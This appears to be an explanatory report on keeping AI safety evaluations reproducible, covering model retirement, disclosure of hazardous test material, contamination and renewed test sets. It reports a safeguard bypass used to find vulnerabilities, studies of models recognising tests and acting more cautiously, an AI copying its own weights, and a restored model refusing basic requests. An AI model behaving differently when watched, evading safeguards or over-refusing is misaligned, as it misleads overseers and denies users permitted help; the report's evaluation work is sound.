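In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. OpenAI's models were used in 69 of the articles, and 18 of those 69 appeared to provide complete code and data. The team could run only five of those 18. Two partly reproduced the original results, and three did not. These studies test skills such as translating code, but their evaluation software resembles that of many safety tests.

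| Problem | Studies affected (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting package versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| An outside service that had closed | 1 |

Retired models are the only problem on this list specific to commercial language models. The team could not restore those models, but missing files and conflicting package versions also stopped it from running some studies. All five studies that used retired models also had another problem, such as missing evaluation code or unspecified package versions. In two of them, the team solved the other problems and ran the parts that used surviving models. Continued access to the old models would have made the biggest difference for those two studies, while the other three would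 have needed further repairs as well.

Many of the 85 articles had failed much earlier. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to recover the experiment. Eight left out exactly which model was used. A frozen artifact that named the model snapshot would have prevented most of these failures, whatever OpenAI did with its models.

Even when the software ran, incomplete records made differing results hard to interpret. One article reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 per cent of programs correctly from Python into other languages. In 15 new runs, Angermeir and colleagues never got more than 56 per cent. The article had not specified a GPT-4 snapshot, so they had to choose one and also rebuild the software environment for the programming languages. A different snapshot or environment could explain some of the gap, as could an error in the original study.

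In another case, a team could not check whether a study's main results still held because OpenAI had retired code-davinci-002, the model used for most of the study. The study had tested a method for improving prompts and found that it raised the quality of code summaries in Java, Python and PHP. The team retested the method on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that may have been newer than the original. The method still helped a little in Java but made the results worse in Python and PHP.

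### Notice periods

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announces the date on its deprecations page and emails API customers who are using the model. The page also lists past announcements, which show how much notice customers received.

| Model | Announcement | Retirement | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and 2.1 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
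| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

Anthropic compared Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the original and corrected airline tasks of τ²-bench. The first two models are no longer available through Anthropic's API, and the third will be retired in January. After that, outsiders will not be able to repeat the comparison there, little more than a year after Anthropic published it. Anthropic gave about two months' notice of every retirement it announced in 2026, although it gave about six months' notice for some earlier models.

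Two months is enough time to rerun most automated tests, but not always enough for a research group to design a new study, raise money for it and collect the data. An evaluator with limited time could run the old model several times to estimate how much its results vary by chance, save full transcripts, and test the likely successor with the same harness. Later evaluators can then compare new models with the successor under current conditions, and use the saved runs to connect those results to the older model.

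A model may remain available on another platform after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's Command R, the gap was 338 days. These gaps give evaluators extra time, but results from the second platform may reflect different filters or serving software. An evaluator who expects to switch should run the test on both platforms while both still offer the model.

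Other hosts may not provide extra time. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers models from several developers, warns customers that it may adjust its schedule to match when providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI retire their models.

### Preserved weights without public access

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledged that retirement restricts research on past models. The company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every later model used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and to preserve the transcripts with a report on the model's use. The interviews cover the model's development and preferences, so their transcripts cannot replace those of a safety test.

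Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights prevents their permanent loss, but the weights stay on its own machines. For outsiders to use a retired model, Anthropic would have to load the weights onto suitable processors and run the model as a service. The company says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts that full access to every old model would be impractical for now, but suggests considering compromises.

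As a compromise, Anthropic could load an old model for a short period when researchers have a good reason to test it, which would cost much less than serving it continuously. To repeat a safety evaluation, however, Anthropic would also need the old system prompt, filters and serving software, and its published commitment covers only the weights. Researchers could still answer questions about the model itself by testing it without those components, as long as nobody presented this as a test of the original product.

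Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. In February 2026, it announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its chat product could continue to talk to the model after its retirement. Researchers can apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers find it unusually interesting. It has not promised the same for other models, so evaluators planning a study of a current Claude model cannot count on having access after that model is retired.

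Häggström's *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should not have made its original promise to keep model weights. If the company had to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them elsewhere. This argument gives little reason to delete an ordinary older model such as Claude 3 Haiku, but it strongly supports allowing exceptions. Exceptions would create a conflict for evaluators, because other people would have good reason to re-examine the safety tests of a model dangerous enough to shut down. Saved transcripts would be less risky to keep than the weights, although some might contain dangerous information.

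### Two models withdrawn without notice

A provider's notice period does not apply when a government forces the provider to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use, and only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

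The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had a strong interest in that conclusion, and outside researchers could not query Fable 5 to check it during the suspension.

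Mythos 5 returned to selected US organisations after the US government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first.

Fable 5 returned under the same name but as a different system. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the name "Fable 5" referred to one configuration for three days, to nothing for 19 days, and then to another.

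If an evaluator had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and repeated the test on 2 July with the same frozen harness, some of the second set of answers might have come from Opus 4.8. The total would then mix the behaviour of two models. The evaluator could separate those answers if the harness had saved the notices about blocked requests. With only the text of each answer, the evaluator might mistake a change in the service for a change in Fable 5.

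*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes users' complaints that the restored model refused basic questions in biology and restricted coding tasks more than before. These complaints are weak evidence of how much the system had changed, because people who notice a problem are more likely to post than people who don't. A better test would compare transcripts from the first three days with answers to the same prompts in July, but anyone who had not saved those transcripts by 12 June could no longer produce them.

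Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. Outsiders can test the new safeguards through the public service but have no access to the old ones.

Anthropic now lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest possible retirement date for Fable 5. That date limits Anthropic but not the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, reported that the Trump administration had still not published its framework for AI models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. An evaluator starting a long study of a new model therefore cannot tell from public rules whether the government might interrupt access, and would be safer saving complete transcripts from the first day.

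## Whether a published safety test stays safe to release and valid to use

Complete transcripts preserve a model's answers after an evaluator loses access to it, but publishing them can be dangerous. If a refusal test asks how to make a weapon and the model complies, the transcript contains the instructions. Few behavioural experiments have this problem, since materials such as a bar chart and a participant's estimates of its heights are harmless. Publication can also make a safety test less valid, because developers may train a new model on web pages that include it, whereas experimenters can recruit people who have never seen their test.

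### Hazardous prompts and answers

A static site cannot check who its visitors are, and deleting a page does not remove the copies they have made. For a test of jailbreaks (ways of disguising a harmful request so that a model answers it), the nonprofit MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged all materials by their worst realistic harm (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). It published the scoring rubric and the judge's measured error rates, but not the disguised prompts or the code that produces them, so outsiders can see how the test works but cannot re-run it.

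Evaluators can sometimes publish the label given to an answer without publishing the answer itself. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, grades answers by how much they disclose. Its developers withhold complete answers at the level they call L3 because those answers contain technical detail, but they can release the labels separately. Readers can then recompute the statistics but cannot check whether the judge labelled the withheld answers correctly.

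### A proposal for three disclosure tiers

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the strength of a safety claim should depend on how much of the evidence others can inspect. Their proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and nobody has tried it yet. It would apply when a paper argues that a highly capable model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate, but not when a paper reports a refusal rate without drawing such a conclusion.

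| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise risks | Everyone gets the prompts, code, rubric, model version and instructions for a re-run | Full ordinary empirical support |
| Controlled | Public release is too risky, but confidential review is possible | A panel or approved auditors see the material; everyone else gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions | Strong but qualified support |
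| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | Nobody outside; the paper states the claim and explains the restriction | Context only, not a decision to release a model |

In an invented example, a developer claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons of mass destruction. A panel inspects the prompts and accepts the claim within its stated scope, but with caveats. The judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8 per cent of a sample, the test did not cover agents, and nobody checked whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. The paper also reports 90 days of use without an escalation in incidents, but this counts only as context because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence.

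Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that the most important safety tests are too sensitive to share by arguing that confidential review already works for patient records and unpatched software flaws. Their proposed panel would exclude people with recent ties to the developer to reduce favouritism, and log all access to the files to reduce the risk of leaks. A trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle and take reviewers an estimated 200 to 300 hours.

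It is also unclear why companies would take part, since they can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their main safety results in system cards, which a conference rule would not cover.

Another objection is that a model in use may behave differently from the one tested. The proposal would require authors to state which version they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards. Readers would then know about the difference, though it would remain.

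*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes another option, delayed release, in which researchers announce that restricted material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and publish it once the risk has fallen. Readers then need some assurance that the material has not changed since the announcement.

### How to commit to a private test set

A hash can provide that assurance if the evaluator publishes it in advance:

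1. The evaluator finishes the test set *m*, including its scoring rules, and generates a long random number *r*.
2. The evaluator joins the two and computes the hash *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*).
3. The evaluator deposits *c* in an independent archive that records the date, and keeps *r* and *m* private.
4. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the scores.
5. Later, reviewers receive *r* and *m*, compute the hash themselves and compare it with *c*.

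Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be *hiding*, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about the test set, and *binding*, meaning that the evaluator cannot feasibly produce a different test set that fits the same *c*. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) explains that a hash-based commitment is binding because it is very hard to find two inputs with the same hash.

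The random number *r* keeps the private prompts hidden. If an evaluator published a plain hash of each prompt, a developer could hash every prompt it suspected, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and look for matches. When the hash also includes *r*, the developer cannot check its guesses this way without knowing *r*.

A match shows that the reviewers have the same file the evaluator had on the recorded date. This rules out, for example, the evaluator dropping awkward prompts from the file after seeing the scores. A match does not show that the evaluator used the prompts or that no developer had seen them. An evaluator could also commit to ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so reviewers should ask about every commitment the evaluator made.

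*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a tool, NoCherry, for checking part of a private set without opening all of it. The data holder commits to each item separately, and a public source of random numbers then decides which items to reveal. Committing to 100,000 items takes a fifth of a second. If a share *f* of a large test set is faulty and reviewers see *k* random items, the chance that they see at least one faulty item is

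1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 5 per cent of the items are faulty, revealing 60 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty item. Revealed prompts are no longer secret, and hazardous ones should go only to vetted reviewers. The tool is planned for use in a video benchmark, and no safety benchmark appears to have adopted it yet.

### Test items in training data

Keeping prompts private also helps keep them out of training data. A public evaluation page puts prompts, scoring rules and model answers in one place, where crawlers that collect training data can easily find them. If a model has trained on a test's items, which researchers call contamination or leakage, its score may reflect memory rather than the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

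Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by deliberately adding between zero and 3,162 copies of a test with 5,000 maths problems to the web text used to train small language models (34 to 344 million parameters). With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the answers without learning the mathematics.

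The threshold of about 100 copies may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies. A leak at a later stage of training can also raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters either on 15,000 clean examples or on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six tests. The model's average score on those tests was 42.5 per cent with the clean data and 53.3 per cent with the leaked tests.

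Leaks also occur in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote that item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

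Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them.

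Such a reversal may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared a standard ranking of public models with one that used paraphrases to control for leakage. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, because leakage had raised most models' scores by similar amounts. This is less reassuring for safety tests, because a regulator with a fixed threshold cares about the score as well as the ranking.

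These studies tested ability, but safety prompts also leak into training data. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests more considerately and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. Both the training data and the test drew on public safety datasets, and 37 of the test's 440 basic prompts (8 per cent) were also in the training data. A model can learn to refuse those exact prompts without becoming safer on others.

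Search agents can also find published test material online during the evaluation, as Epoch AI warned. *Glasseek* (2026) recommends blocking the relevant sites and restricting the agent's access to files.

### Models that recognise a safety test

A model that has never seen a test's prompts may still recognise them as a test. If it then behaves more cautiously than it would with a real user, the score makes it look safer than it is.

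*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study.

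The team also gave 35 models the same 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public safety test, with different introductions.

| Introduction to the prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Compliance fell by about five percentage points when the models were told about a grader, and by slightly more when they were told the situation was real. The first drop fits the worry that models behave differently when they know they are being tested, but some models may become more careful whenever a prompt suggests that their answer matters. Results also varied widely between models and depended on the choice of judge. With a simple judge that searched for keywords, compliance was almost the same in all three conditions.

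Models that seem to recognize a test may be responding to its layout rather than its purpose. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated the two, the best AUROC fell to 0.62, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* raises the same doubt about probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect test recognition from a model's internal activity.

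Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied such probes to an open-weight Llama model and found that they classified current safety evaluations as tests. That result could reflect the evaluations' format as much as any understanding the model has of their purpose. The distinction matters little for a published score if the format itself changes how the model behaves.

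Evaluators cannot rely on transcripts to show when a model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Someone searching the saved transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

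### Scores at the ceiling

A test can also stop being useful because too many models do well on it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that on one safety test from 2023, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request. The test cannot rank those 11, although some of them may be safer than others.

A model that scores perfectly by refusing all *n* prompts in a random sample could still have a true compliance rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 1.5 per cent for 200 prompts and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

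Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, which they call saturation, in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, and calculated an index

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means the test can hardly separate the top five models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

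That count depends on how the team calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the full number. Suppose the best model scores 98 per cent on a 250-item test and the fifth best scores 94. The team's method gives an index of 0.72, which counts as high saturation. Using the full 250 would give 0.005, which counts as very low. The ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable because it stayed similar when the team varied the method.

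Larger test sets were less saturated. Older ones were somewhat more saturated, but that trend was not statistically significant. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, although the sample included only four private tests. Keeping a test private can protect it from leakage, but models may still improve until the test is too easy.

A saturated safety test is still useful for detecting deterioration, such as when every recent model refuses all its prompts but a new model does not.

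### Fixed and renewed tests

A fixed test lets evaluators compare a model from 2026 with one from 2028 on identical prompts. But by 2028 the prompts may have leaked, and most models may refuse all of them. Replacing the prompts helps with both problems, but then a change in the score could come from the new prompts instead of the model. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes two common responses to leakage: "living" benchmarks that developers constantly update, and private tests that run on the evaluator's own server. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a finding that most existing remedies do not both resist leakage and keep measuring the same thing.

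MLCommons combines public and private prompts in AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give hazardous answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. The official set, which determines a model's grade, is confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set while watching for signs that models have adapted to the old ones.

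Because the two sets come from one pool, a model should do about equally well on both. If a model gave hazardous answers to 2 per cent of the practice prompts and 5 per cent of the official ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer would probably have tuned the model to the practice set.

MLCommons also keeps the exact models in its judge secret. Otherwise a developer could use the judge as a filter on its own chatbot and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot rescore saved answers with the same judge.

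An evaluator who builds on this design could add a hash commitment for the private set and carry some prompts over from each version to the next.

| Part of the test | Who can read it | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen public prompts | Everyone | Showing what the test measures and allowing anyone to re-run it | Likely to leak |
| Committed private prompts | The evaluator and vetted reviewers | Checking whether good results on the public prompts carry over | Outsiders must trust the reviewers |
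| Prompts shared between versions | Some public, some private | Linking old scores to new ones | More exposure with each version |
| Reserve prompts | The evaluator | Replacing leaked or overly easy prompts | May be harder or easier than the old ones |

Suppose model A refused 90 per cent of the prompts in version 1 of a test. Version 2 has 1,000 prompts, 200 from version 1 and 800 new. Model B refused 95 per cent of the shared prompts and 85 per cent of the new ones, or 87 per cent overall, so it looks less safe than A. But if A also refused 90 per cent of the shared prompts, B did better on the only prompts that both models received.

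Item response theory, a method from educational testing that Xiao and Cheng also use, can put both models on one scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a model refuses a prompt is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse and *b* is the difficulty of the prompt. The difference *θ* − *b* equals the logarithm of the odds of refusal. On the shared prompts, this is 2.94 for B and 2.20 for A, so B's *θ* is about 0.75 higher. B's value on the new prompts is 1.73, so A's would be about 0.99, a refusal rate of 73 per cent. On the whole of version 2, A would therefore score about 76 per cent, against 87 for B.

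This estimate assumes that the prompts within each group are equally difficult. With only 200 shared prompts, the five-point gap between A and B has a margin of error of about five points, so a real test would need more shared prompts. If A is still available, the evaluator should run it on version 2 instead of relying on the estimate. Once the provider has retired A, the shared prompts are the only direct way to compare it with B.

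The calculation also fails if B trained on the shared prompts. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some of the prompts private. If B outperforms A only on the public ones, that suggests they leaked into B's training data.

When the evaluator retires private prompts, it can publish the harmless ones. If it committed to each prompt separately, it can also release the random numbers used in the hashes, so that anyone can check the published prompts against the original hashes. It can share hazardous prompts with vetted reviewers instead. New prompts should vary in format as well as content, or models may still recognise them as a test. The evaluator should also replace private prompts regularly, because every run on a hosted model sends them to the provider.
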